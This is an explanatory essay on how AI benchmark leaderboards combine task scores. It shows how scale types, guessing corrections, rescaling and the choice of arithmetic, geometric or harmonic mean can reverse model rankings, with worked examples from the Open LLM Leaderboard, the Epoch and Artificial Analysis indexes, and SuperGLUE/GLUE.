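When each task's scale has its own arbitrary unit and zero, the ranking can depend only on which model won each task, because changing a unit can make any lead as large or as small as one likes. Suppose model 1 wins the first task, model 2 wins the second, and the average puts model 1 ahead. Then model 1 must stay ahead however small its lead on the first task and however large its deficit on the second. If the ranking is continuous, model 2 still can't move ahead when that lead shrinks to zero, even though it then ties on the first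 task and wins the second. The second task therefore has no effect on the ranking. Applying the same reasoning to all the tasks leaves a ranking based on one task alone, which Welsch calls "dictatorial". He and Udo Ebert also showed in 2004 that no continuous ranking is possible if every task must make some difference.

Mixing scale types can have the same effect. Some water-quality indexes combine temperature, whose unit and zero are both arbitrary, with pollutant amounts, for which only the unit is arbitrary. According to Welsch, no formula combines the two meaningfully.

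Marichal describes an air-quality scale that runs from 1 for unhealthy to 5 for excellent, and notes that the labels 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23 would work just as well. Suppose one city's air is unsatisfactory on two days and good on a third, while another's is acceptable on all three. With the labels 1 to 5, the first city's arithmetic mean is 2.7 and the second's is 3. With the other labels, the first city leads by 9.7 to 8. The median and the minimum put the second city ahead whichever labels are used, because they pick out one of the grades without doing arithmetic. If all tasks share such a scale and count equally, the only useful rules are those that pick a fixed position in the sorted list of grades. These rules ignore much of the evidence, so a model could improve on four of nine tasks without changing its median.

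### A guessing correction that changes the order

Percentages seem to have an obvious zero, but on a multiple-choice test a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. With four options per question, guessing yields 25% on average. Testers can subtract those 25 points so that zero means no better than guessing. Suppose two models each take two such tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
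|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, accuracy | 35 | 65 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| Model 2, accuracy | 45 | 50 | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Model 1, minus 25 | 10 | 40 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Model 2, minus 25 | 20 | 25 | 22.5 | 22.4 | 22.2 |

The arithmetic mean favours model 1 by 2.5 points both before and after the correction for chance, but the geometric mean favours model 1 before the correction and model 2 after it. On the first test, the correction raises the ratio of model 2's score to model 1's from 1.29 to 2. On the second test, it raises the ratio of model 1's score to model 2's only from 1.3 to 1.6. For these scores, subtracting more than 5 points is enough to put model 2 ahead on the geometric mean.

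The harmonic mean ranks model 2 higher both times, but only because of these particular numbers. Moving the scale's zero point can also change how the harmonic mean orders models.

Testers often also divide the corrected scores by 0.75, so that a perfect score is 100 again. When every test has four options per question, this multiplies all the scores by the same number and doesn't change any of the rankings.

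The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among all the options. A model that can rule out two of the three wrong options will get half of its guesses right. A model can also score below 25% by bad luck, which makes its corrected score negative and rules out the geometric and harmonic means.

### Is accuracy a ratio scale?

A test score is on a ratio scale if it is read as a count of correct answers. Stevens placed counting foremost among the ratio scales, and a model that scores 60% on a test has answered twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 30%. Under this reading, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are all legitimate summaries.

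However, most leaderboard readers care about ability, and the same percentages are much weaker evidence about that. The designers of the second test above could double its length by adding either easy questions that both models answer correctly or hard questions that neither does.

| Second test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Arithmetic means | Geometric means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 50 | 50.0 and 47.5 | 47.7 and 47.4 |
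| With easy questions added | 82.5 | 75 | 58.8 and 60.0 | 53.7 and 58.1 |
| With impossible questions added | 32.5 | 25 | 33.8 and 35.0 | 33.7 and 33.5 |

The models score the same on the new questions, yet adding either kind puts model 2 ahead on the arithmetic mean. Adding impossible questions halves every score on the test, which only changes the unit, so the ranking by geometric mean stays the same. Adding easy questions halves every score and then adds 50, which also changes the zero, and the ranking by geometric mean reverses. If the mix of easy and impossible questions is an accident of test design, each test has its own arbitrary unit and zero, and no average that uses both tests gives a reliable ranking.

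Benchmark designers can defend the mix of questions as deliberate. If the questions fairly sample the work people want done, a score of 60% means the model can do 60% of that work, and adding trivial questions would misrepresent that work. This defence is good for suites drawn from real jobs but weak for puzzles chosen because they are hard for current models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates each test's difficulty, has an arbitrary zero and unit, like Celsius. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150) can be compared with other gaps on the scale, but because the zero is arbitrary, it does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

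Even on a true ratio scale, a test can be scored by right answers or by wrong ones, and with a geometric mean that choice can change the ranking. Suppose model 3 scores 99% and 60% on two tests, and model 4 scores 90% and 67%. Model 4 has the higher geometric mean accuracy, 77.7% to 77.1%, but model 3 has a much lower geometric mean error rate, 6.3% to 18.2%. The arithmetic mean ranks the models the same way for accuracy and error, because average accuracy and average error always add up to 100%.

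### The dispute over search metrics

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about scale types for years. One of their standard metrics is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. It is 1 if that result comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and 0 if there is no relevant result. Researchers average it over many queries.

Norbert Fuhr objected in 2017 that averaging reciprocal ranks is invalid because reciprocal rank is not an interval scale. The score falls by 0.5 when the first relevant result moves from first place to second, the same as the drop from second place to finding no relevant result. Tetsuya Sakai replied in 2020 that this was one view among several and that journals should be careful about requiring authors to follow it.

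In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr extended the criticism to most metrics in the field, on the ground that their possible values are not evenly spaced. They replaced each metric with an evenly spaced version. For the first four positions, the two versions of reciprocal rank look like this:

| Position of first relevant result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | None |
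|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Evenly spaced | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose engine A places the first relevant result first for one query and fourth for another, while engine B places it second both times. A leads on average reciprocal rank, 0.625 to 0.5, but B leads on the evenly spaced version, 3 to 2.5. The two scores disagree because average reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the harmonic mean of the positions, while the evenly spaced version depends on their arithmetic mean.

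Ferrante and colleagues found that the original metrics disagreed with one another more than the evenly spaced versions did on several TREC collections. Switching to the evenly spaced versions also affected statistical significance tests, and they asked how many published findings would still hold after the switch.

Alistair Moffat, whose 2009 work with Ravana compared averages for search results, rejected the argument in 2022. In his view, a metric's values need not be evenly spaced if each has an outside justification, such as how useful a list of results is to the person searching. If people rarely look past the first result, a large gap between first and second place is correct, and spacing the values evenly makes the metric worse. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) accused him of misunderstanding what an interval scale is and of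 missing the idea of meaningfulness altogether. It added that arguing over which metrics count as interval scales could hinder progress.

Moffat's argument is stronger where evidence about users exists, because most people want a search metric to average usefulness. Spacing ranks evenly also assumes that moving from fourth place to third is worth as much as moving from second to first. But under Moffat's defence, whoever chose the numbers has to justify them. Without some evidence that first place is worth twice as much as second, the order of engines A and B is a product of the formula.

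### Objections to the whole approach

Stevens was less strict than many of his followers. He thought that most scales in psychology were ordinal, so averaging them was strictly speaking "illegal", but he conceded that it often led to fruitful results and that banning it would serve little purpose. He warned that the average is wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

The psychometrician Frederic Lord mocked Stevens's restrictions in 1953 with a story about football shirts. A professor sells shirt numbers from a machine, and the first-year players complain that theirs are too low. The numbers are only labels, so Stevens's rules forbid averaging them. A statistician averages them anyway and shows that the first-years were very unlikely to get such low numbers by chance. He explains that the calculation doesn't depend on what the numbers represent.

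Defenders of Stevens can accept the calculation because the players were complaining about the numbers on their shirts, and relabeling the shirts would change what they were complaining about. The restriction applies to conclusions about something the numbers stand for, such as how good the players are. Similarly, it is safe to say that Model 1 answered more questions correctly on average, but the claim that it is more capable needs an argument about the scale.

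Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), object that the four types had come to govern statistical practice and software design despite unanswered criticisms. They argue that a scale type depends on the question being asked, not on the numbers themselves. At a raffle where guests had received numbered tickets as they arrived, the winning number was 126. One guest used it as a label when she checked whether she had won, then as a count when she remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. One of the two authors, who held ticket 56, used it to compare order of arrival and concluded that he had come too early.

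This objection is sound against software that forbids an average because of how someone has labelled a column. It is weaker against the theorems, which state what follows from a given set of allowed changes. It also means that a leaderboard's designers cannot look up the scale type of accuracy in a table. They have to say what they want the percentages to show, and the permitted averages depend on their answer.

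Passing the test is also only a minimum requirement. Roberts and colleagues argue that an index must be useful for the decision as well as meaningful, and that usefulness has no comparable mathematical definition. For example, ranking models by their worst task is meaningful when all tasks share a scale, but it doesn't help someone who will only use the model for translation.

When nothing fixes the units and zeros, Welsch suggests calculating many versions of an index, with different rescalings and averages, and reporting how often each side ranks higher. For the two models in the guessing example, applying the three means to both versions of the scores gives six comparisons, and each model wins three. The tally shows that the ranking is fragile, but a model's share of wins is not the probability that it is better, because that share depends on which versions someone chose to include.

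## How rescaling scores before averaging sets hidden weights

Leaderboards often rescale task scores before averaging them so that tasks with different units or chance levels are comparable. Rescaling also changes how much each raw point on a task adds to the average. The arithmetic mean of rescaled scores is therefore a weighted mean of the raw scores, even on a leaderboard that nominally weights tasks equally. These hidden weights can reverse the ranking of two models even when their answers and the averaging rule stay the same.

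### Where the weights come from

Testers give two new hypothetical models two tasks, one with four options per question and one with free responses. Guessing earns almost nothing on the free-response task, so the testers correct only the four-option task for chance, by subtracting 25 from each percentage score and dividing the result by 0.75.

| | Four-option task | Free-response task | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
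|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw | 70 | 40 | 55.0 | 52.9 | 50.9 |
| Model B, raw | 55 | 57 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| Model A, rescaled | 60 | 40 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| Model B, rescaled | 40 | 57 | 48.5 | 47.7 | 47.0 |

Rescaling moves the lead from B to A on all three means, so anyone who compared only the averaging rules would wrongly conclude that the ranking was robust.

In general, suppose a leaderboard rescales task i so that a low reference lᵢ becomes 0 and a high reference uᵢ becomes 100. The rescaled score is

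yᵢ = 100(xᵢ − lᵢ) / (uᵢ − lᵢ)

When the leaderboard averages these scores, the terms in lᵢ add up to the same constant for every model, so they don't affect the order. The order depends only on a weighted sum of the raw scores, in which each task's weight is inversely proportional to its range, uᵢ − lᵢ. In the example the ranges are 75 and 100, so the weights are in the ratio 4 to 3, or about 57% and 43%. A is 15 points ahead on the first task and 17 behind on the second. With equal weights A would rank lower, but with weights of 4 and 3 its lead counts for 60 and its deficit for 51, so it ranks higher.

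| Options per question | Chance level | Range | Value of one raw point, relative to free response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 25 | 75 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 1.11 |
| Free response | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |

If every test has the same number of answer options, the hidden weights are equal, which is why the correction for guessing in the previous section did not change the ranking by arithmetic mean.

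The unequal weights can make sense if the goal is to measure knowledge. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected accuracy on a four-option test is 25 + 75k percent. One raw point then corresponds to 1.33 points of knowledge, so weighting this test 4 to 3 against one where guessing earns nothing counts knowledge equally on both. Someone who cares about the number of correct answers has no reason to use these weights. Rescaling also increases the margin of error on the four-option test, for example from 3 points to 4.

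### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, evaluated more than 11,000 of them for a leaderboard that became a standard reference and is now archived. The original version averaged raw scores. In June 2024, a second version introduced six harder benchmarks and rescaled the scores on each so that random guessing earned 0 and a perfect result earned 100.

Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, which announced the change, acknowledged that it "can be seen as changing the weight assigned to each benchmark". The science test GPQA has four options per question and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro has ten, while the mathematics test MATH has free-response questions. A raw point on GPQA therefore counted as much as 1.33 raw points on MATH, and a raw point on MMLU-Pro counted as much as 1.11.

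Rescaling showed more clearly which tests were hard. On raw averages, the hardest appeared to be MATH and MMLU-Pro. After rescaling, they were MATH and GPQA, because most models did little better than chance on GPQA. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which came second overall with 36.67, had a rescaled GPQA score of 4.92, while the same model before instruction training had 19.67. These correspond to raw scores of about 28.7% and 39.8%. This gap makes a difference of 2.5 points in a six-benchmark average after rescaling, compared with 1.8 before.

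Hugging Face illustrated the effect on rankings with two imaginary models. Model A scores 0 on a free-response test and 52 on a two-option test, and model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on raw scores, and the post puts B ahead after rescaling, with 5 points to "almost 0". By the stated formula A's average is 2, and the reason for the swap is different from what it seems:

| | Free response | Two-option | Average |
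|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw | 0 | 52 | 26 |
| Model B, raw | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Model A, rescaled | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Model B, rescaled | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Model B, rescaled, with negative scores raised to 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Rescaling doubles the weight of the two-option test, where A is ahead, so rescaling alone extends A's lead from 1 point to 7. B wins only if scores below chance count as zero. Hugging Face counts them as zero because it considers a score of 40% an unlucky random result. That is plausible on a test of 100 questions, where about 3% of models guessing at random would score 40% or lower. On 1,000 questions almost none would, and a score of 40% would point to some systematic fault.

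The post also compared the old top ten with the new one. Five models kept fairly stable positions: Qwen2-72B-Instruct (first on the new list, with 43.02), Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, Command R+ and Smaug-72B. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium was third on the new list. This comparison can't show how much the rescaling mattered, because Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks at the same time. A clean test would rank the same models on the same six benchmarks twice, once with raw scores and once with rescaled scores.

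### Atari scores relative to human play

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, have long compared their methods on dozens of Atari video games. Points in different games aren't comparable, so researchers usually rescale each game until random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100. This divides scores by the tester's margin over random play, so each raw point gets a large hidden weight in games where that margin is small. Rescaled scores also aren't capped at 100. An agent can beat the tester many times over, and a few games where this happens can dominate the mean.

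Many papers therefore reported the median score across games instead, but an agent can fail completely at nearly half the games without changing its median. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) proposed the interquartile mean as a compromise. It pools the scores from all games and training runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The table applies the three summaries to hypothetical agents with one run on each of eight games.

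| Agent | Scores, from lowest to highest | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 4,000 | 535 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150 | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150 | 81 | 115 | 90 |

Agent 1 has by far the highest mean, but 93% of it comes from one game. The median doesn't separate agent 2 from agent 3, even though agent 3 plays three games no better than at random. Both comparisons come out right with the interquartile mean, but it leaves out the lowest scores, so agent 2 could drop to zero on its two worst games and still score 115. That is acceptable in a summary of typical performance, but less so for someone who needs an agent that can play every game. The games that the interquartile mean keeps also still have hidden weights, so a more skilled human tester on some games could change the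 order of the agents.

Research on forecasting has the same problem of unrelated units and solves it with the geometric mean. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) compare models on 100 tasks, such as predicting energy demand or retail sales. They divide each model's error by that of a simple baseline and take the geometric mean of the ratios. Following Fleming and Wallace, they note that the choice of baseline then can't affect the ranking, provided every ratio falls within the limits they set, 0.01 and 100. The choice can also affect the ranking when a model crashes or runs out of time, because the model is then given the baseline's error and a worse baseline would mean a harsher penalty.

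### When a task stops separating models

The gap between two models' weighted averages is the sum of their gaps on each task, each multiplied by the task's weight. A task's influence on the ranking therefore depends on both its weight and how far apart the models' scores are. A saturated task, on which the leading models all score close to the maximum, loses nearly all its influence even though its nominal weight stays the same.

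Suppose three models take two equally weighted tasks:

| | Saturated task | Hard task | Mean of raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 40 | 69.0 |
| Model B | 96 | 60 | 78.0 |
| Model C | 95 | 20 | 57.5 |

The saturated task can separate two of these models by at most 1.5 points in the average, and the hard task by up to 20. Because scores on the saturated task span only 3 points, it can reorder two models only if they are less than 3 points apart on the hard task. The saturated task has even less influence on the geometric mean, because A scores only 2% higher than B on it, while B scores 50% higher than A on the hard task.

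Rescaling by the observed range, which gives the best model 100 and the worst 0, is one way to restore the influence of a saturated task. In the example, A then gets 100 and 50, for an average of 75, and B gets 33.3 and 100, for an average of 66.7. A moves into first place because of a 2-point lead, which amounts to four answers on a 200-question test.

Rescaling this way also makes the weights depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. If a fourth model is added with scores of 80 on the saturated task and 20 on the hard one, the range of scores on the saturated task grows from 3 points to 18. A still averages 75, but B's average rises to 94.4 and B regains the lead, although neither model's answers have changed.

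Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks saturate in one to three years. Replacing saturated benchmarks keeps a leaderboard informative, but each replacement also changes the weights.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis has repeatedly changed its index for this reason. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro, the mathematics contest AIME 2025 and the programming test LiveCodeBench. VentureBeat described the overhaul as a response to tests becoming obsolete almost as fast as models improve. The table compares the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) listed in June with those of version 5.0.1, current since November.

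| Category | Version 4.1, June 2026 | Version 5.0.1, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, later Knowledge Work | GDPval-AA v2 20%, τ³-Bench Banking 14% | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 16%, SciCode 8% | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Humanity's Last Exam 12%, GPQA 6%, CritPt 6% | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard subset) 10% |
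| General | AA-Omniscience 12%, AA-LCR 6% | AA-Omniscience v1.1 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

No test from June remains in the same form, and some of the changes alter the hidden weights. CritPt, a test of research physics, had a nominal weight of 10% immediately before and after the move to version 5.0. But the index leaves out 30 of the new version's 70 problems, which seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. For models that solve all 30, this rescales scores exactly as a correction for chance would. A score of 30/70, or 43%, becomes 0, and 100% stays 100%. Each remaining problem is worth 1/40 of the score instead of 1/70, or 1.75 times as much. If one such model solves seven more problems than another, it leads by 1.75 points on the index, instead of the 1 point it would lead by with the full set.

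Rescaling Elo ratings also gives the office-work test AA-Briefcase a hidden weight. Artificial Analysis says it may revise the rescaling settings as models improve. Halving the divisor would double the value of each Elo point but leave the published weight at 15%.

Comparing successive versions is a rough test of how easily the order changes. Under version 3.0, AIgazine gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 scores of 73 each and Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 70. Under version 4.0, GPT-5.2 had 51, Claude Opus 4.5 had 49 and Gemini 3 Pro had 48, so Gemini fell from a tie for first to third. But the tests and their weights had both changed, and the three models' scores were close in both versions.

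The category scores that Raschka lists for Mistral Large 4 average 26.05 with the current equal weights. The same scores would average 27.2 with June's category weights of 34%, 24%, 24% and 18%. The shift is only about 1 point, but second and third place in version 4.0 were 1 point apart. Other models' totals would also change, so the order depends on how the models' strengths differ across categories.

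If one model leads another by 10 points in coding, trails it by 6 in general and ties in the other two categories, its overall lead with equal weights is 1 point. Each percentage point of weight moved from coding to general reduces that lead by 0.16 points, so the models swap places once coding falls below 18.75% and general rises above 31.25%. The order of two models with similar relative strengths could withstand far larger changes. Leaderboards could publish the change in weights needed to reverse each close pair, since calculating it requires only the category scores.

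### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids choosing percentages by hand. It treats each model's capability C as an unknown number and gives each benchmark two more unknowns, a difficulty D and a slope α. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes:

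| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the published scores. This lets it compare models that have taken different tests. A score of 59% on WeirdML and one of 72% on ARC-AGI both indicate a capability of about 150, whereas plain averaging would treat them as 13 points apart. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. Missing results are normal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

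The formula also automatically reduces the influence of saturated tests. At an expected score of 50% on ARC-AGI, one more point of capability raises the expected score by about 5.3 percentage points. At 95%, it raises it by only 1.0. Epoch AI assumes that scores near the extremes are also less noisy, but the noise shrinks less than the effect of capability does. At 95%, the assumed noise is 44% of its value at 50%, while the effect of capability is 19% of its value there. A score of 95% is therefore less precise evidence of a model's capability, though the same test can still separate weaker models that score around 50%. A single fixed weight for all models can't reflect this difference.

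Joint estimation doesn't remove every hidden weight. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty, with the same questions and answers, would essentially double its weight. The choice of benchmarks matters for the same reason. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Adding more coding tests would therefore tend to favour Claude, without anyone assigning coding a larger weight.

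Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks mattered by refitting the model 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks. The median estimate of progress at the frontier was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 using all the benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared recent benchmarks whose results AI companies had publicized with others whose results the companies had not. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicized benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large.

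These results support using the index to track progress over time. They are weaker evidence about rank order, because the trend can stay the same while models trade places. At the time, the top ten models were all within about 0.2 units. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 tied at 2.51, with o4-mini at 2.47, so a modest change in the mix of benchmarks could have reordered them. The current version gives a 90% interval for each model's capability, but the interval doesn't account for how the estimate might change if Epoch AI had chosen other benchmarks.

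## What happens when published leaderboards are averaged again

Microsoft reported that an enlarged version of its language model DeBERTa had scored higher than people on SuperGLUE, by 90.3 to 89.8. Shavrina and Malykh argued that the arithmetic mean was the wrong way to combine such scores. They averaged the May 2021 results of four language leaderboards again, using the geometric and harmonic means. People then came first on SuperGLUE and its predecessor, GLUE, and Shavrina and Malykh concluded that models had not yet reached the human level on SuperGLUE.

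This is probably the best-known claim of a reversal on an AI leaderboard. The new recalculation below uses the published task scores. It shows that on both leaderboards the set of tests changed along with the mean, and that the change in tests accounts for most of the reported result.

### People and DeBERTa on SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE's official score is the arithmetic mean of eight tasks. Entrants also submit answers to two diagnostic tests. AX-b covers a broad range of linguistic and world knowledge, and AX-g checks whether a model treats pronouns differently depending on gender. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) presents the diagnostics as tools for analysing models and leaves them out of the average.

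Shavrina and Malykh printed the official arithmetic means, which cover the eight tasks, but calculated their geometric and harmonic means from all ten columns. Averaging the ten columns exactly reproduces their geometric and harmonic means for people (88.73 and 87.96) and for DeBERTa (87.60 and 86.89). The next table gives all three means for both sets of tests.

| | Eight tasks: arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Ten columns: arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
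|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 90.3 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 88.3 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| T5 + Meena | 90.2 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 87.7 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
| People | 89.8 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 89.4 | 88.7 | 88.0 |
| T5 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 88.5 | 87.2 | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| Nezha Plus | 86.7 | 86.2 | 85.7 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| PAI Albert | 86.1 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 85.2 |

DeBERTa beats people on the eight tasks under every mean, but adding the two diagnostics, AX-b and AX-g, puts people ahead under every mean. People outscore DeBERTa by 9.9 points on AX-b and 6.0 on AX-g, while DeBERTa's lead over the eight tasks totals only 4 points. People would lead on the arithmetic mean even if each diagnostic had just over a quarter of the weight of an ordinary task.

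Shavrina and Malykh also reported that PAI Albert and Nezha Plus swap places. The extra columns cause that swap too. Nezha Plus leads on the eight tasks whichever mean is used, but it scores 58.0 on AX-b, while PAI Albert scores 75.6.

Changing only the mean, from arithmetic to harmonic, lowers people's standing. DeBERTa's lead over them grows from 0.5 points to 1.2, because their lowest score on the eight tasks is 66.9, on a reading test called MultiRC, where DeBERTa scores 76.0. People are also ahead of T5 on the arithmetic and geometric means but 0.2 points behind it on the harmonic mean, so they drop from third place to fourth.

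There is a case for including the diagnostics, since they test language understanding and models were much weaker on AX-b than on most of the scored tasks. But that is an argument about which tests should count, not about how to average them. If the diagnostics are included, humans rank first even with the arithmetic mean.

### The missing scores on GLUE

On the nine tasks of GLUE, the official averages were 87.1 for people and 90.8 for DeBERTa, and people ranked sixteenth. When Shavrina and Malykh used the geometric mean instead, people scored 86.91 and DeBERTa 86.25, and people moved up to first.

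Their table leaves out two of the tasks, RTE and WNLI, so the calculation can't be repeated from it alone. RTE tests the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and WNLI tests the same skill with sentences where the answer depends on what a pronoun refers to. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) gives human scores of 93.6 on RTE and 95.9 on WNLI. DeBERTa scored 93.2 and 94.5, according to a January 2022 copy of the leaderboard reprinted in *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023).

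With these added there are ten columns, because one task, MNLI, has two. The ten columns give people a geometric mean of 86.91 and a harmonic mean of 86.16, exactly as printed. They give DeBERTa 90.52 and 90.14, far above the printed 86.25 and 84.78. DeBERTa's printed means must therefore include an eleventh score, and a low one. Each mean can be solved for it separately:

- A geometric mean of 86.25 over eleven scores fixes their product. Dividing by the ten known scores leaves 53.2.
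- A harmonic mean of 84.78 over eleven scores fixes the sum of their reciprocals at 0.12975. The ten known scores supply 0.11094, and the remaining 0.0188 is the reciprocal of 53.2.

The obvious candidate is GLUE's diagnostic test, which the official score also omits. *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark* lists a diagnostic score of 53.1 for an earlier T5 entry. Adding that score to T5's ten columns reproduces both means Shavrina and Malykh printed for T5, 85.92 and 84.48. So they seem to have averaged eleven columns for the models and ten for people.

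Wang and colleagues give a human score of 0.80 on the diagnostic, on a scale where 1 is perfect. According to Shavrina and Malykh, it comes from six language researchers who labelled 50 sentence pairs. Treating the score as 80 out of 100 allows a comparison on eleven columns as well.

| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, as printed | 87.10 | 86.91 | 86.16 |
| DeBERTa, as printed | 90.80 | 86.25 | 84.78 |
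| People, ten shared columns | 87.59 | 86.91 | 86.16 |
| DeBERTa, ten shared columns | 90.87 | 90.52 | 90.14 |
| People, with diagnostic | 86.90 | 86.25 | 85.56 |
| DeBERTa, with diagnostic | 87.44 | 86.25 | 84.78 |

DeBERTa clearly beats people on the ten shared columns under all three means. When the diagnostic is included for both, DeBERTa leads on the arithmetic mean, the two tie on the geometric mean, and people lead on the harmonic mean. This reversal supports part of the original claim, but it rests on one small experiment and requires counting a test that GLUE's designers kept out of the score. People would need a diagnostic score above about 73 to lead on the harmonic mean and above 86 to lead on the arithmetic mean.

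Shavrina and Malykh defend the harmonic mean by analogy with the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). The analogy is weak because GLUE tasks don't trade off against each other the way precision and recall do. A system can get perfect recall by answering "yes" to everything, so high recall shouldn't make up for poor precision. But a model can't raise its grammar score on GLUE by ignoring the paraphrase tasks.

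The uncertainty in the human scores is also larger than the effect of choosing a different mean. Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers, gave them 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test examples. On the examples where all five agreed, the human average rises from 87.1 to 93.7, while the average for BERT, an earlier model, rises only from 80.5 to 83.5. On one task, spotting duplicate questions, Nangia and Bowman struggled to write short instructions that matched the official labels, and the crowdworkers did worse than BERT. On the grammar task, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study.

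SuperGLUE's human scores also come from more than one procedure. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that four came from the papers that introduced the tasks, and that SuperGLUE's designers measured the rest. Switching from the arithmetic to the harmonic mean changes the gap between people and DeBERTa on SuperGLUE's eight tasks by only 0.7 points.

### Checking a table by the order of its means

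Readers can catch some of these errors without redoing the whole calculation. The arithmetic mean can't be below the geometric mean, the geometric mean can't be below the harmonic mean, and all three must lie between the lowest and highest scores. Seven rows that Shavrina and Malykh printed for the other two leaderboards break these rules. They cover all five models listed for XTREME and both models listed for XGLUE's text-generation tasks. Three of the seven rows are shown here.

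| Leaderboard and model | Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTREME, VECO | 88.6, 75.4, 72.4, 92.1 | 81.10 | 81.70 | 81.27 |
| XGLUE text generation, Unicoder | 10.6, 10.7 | 10.70 | 9.10 | 10.65 |
| XGLUE text generation, MP-Tune | 8.1, 9.4 | 8.70 | 7.10 | 8.70 |

VECO's arithmetic mean is the smallest of its three means, as it is for the other four XTREME models. This would be impossible if all three averaged the same numbers. The arithmetic mean of the four category scores shown is 82.1, but XTREME's official score averages nine tasks, three of which are in question answering, VECO's weakest category. Weighting the categories by their number of tasks gives about 81.0, which matches the printed figure apart from rounding. The other two means weight the four categories equally.

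In the XGLUE rows, the geometric mean is below the lowest score. The correct values are 10.65 and 8.73.

None of these errors changes a ranking. On XGLUE, no mean could reverse the order of the models, because the higher-ranked model in each pair scores at least as well on every task. Unicoder beats MP-Tune on both generation tasks, and a model called FILTER ties with Unicoder on one of the nine language-understanding tasks and beats it on the rest. This explains the stable ranking better than the large difference in quality between the models, which is the reason Shavrina and Malykh give.

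XTREME's human row shows how much a missing result could distort a geometric mean. Nobody had measured people on sentence retrieval, and the table contains 0.00001 in that cell. Shavrina and Malykh left this value out, which gives people a geometric mean of 93.2 over the other three categories. Including it would have reduced that to 1.7 and put people last. People beat every listed model on all three measured categories, so they deserve first place at least on those.

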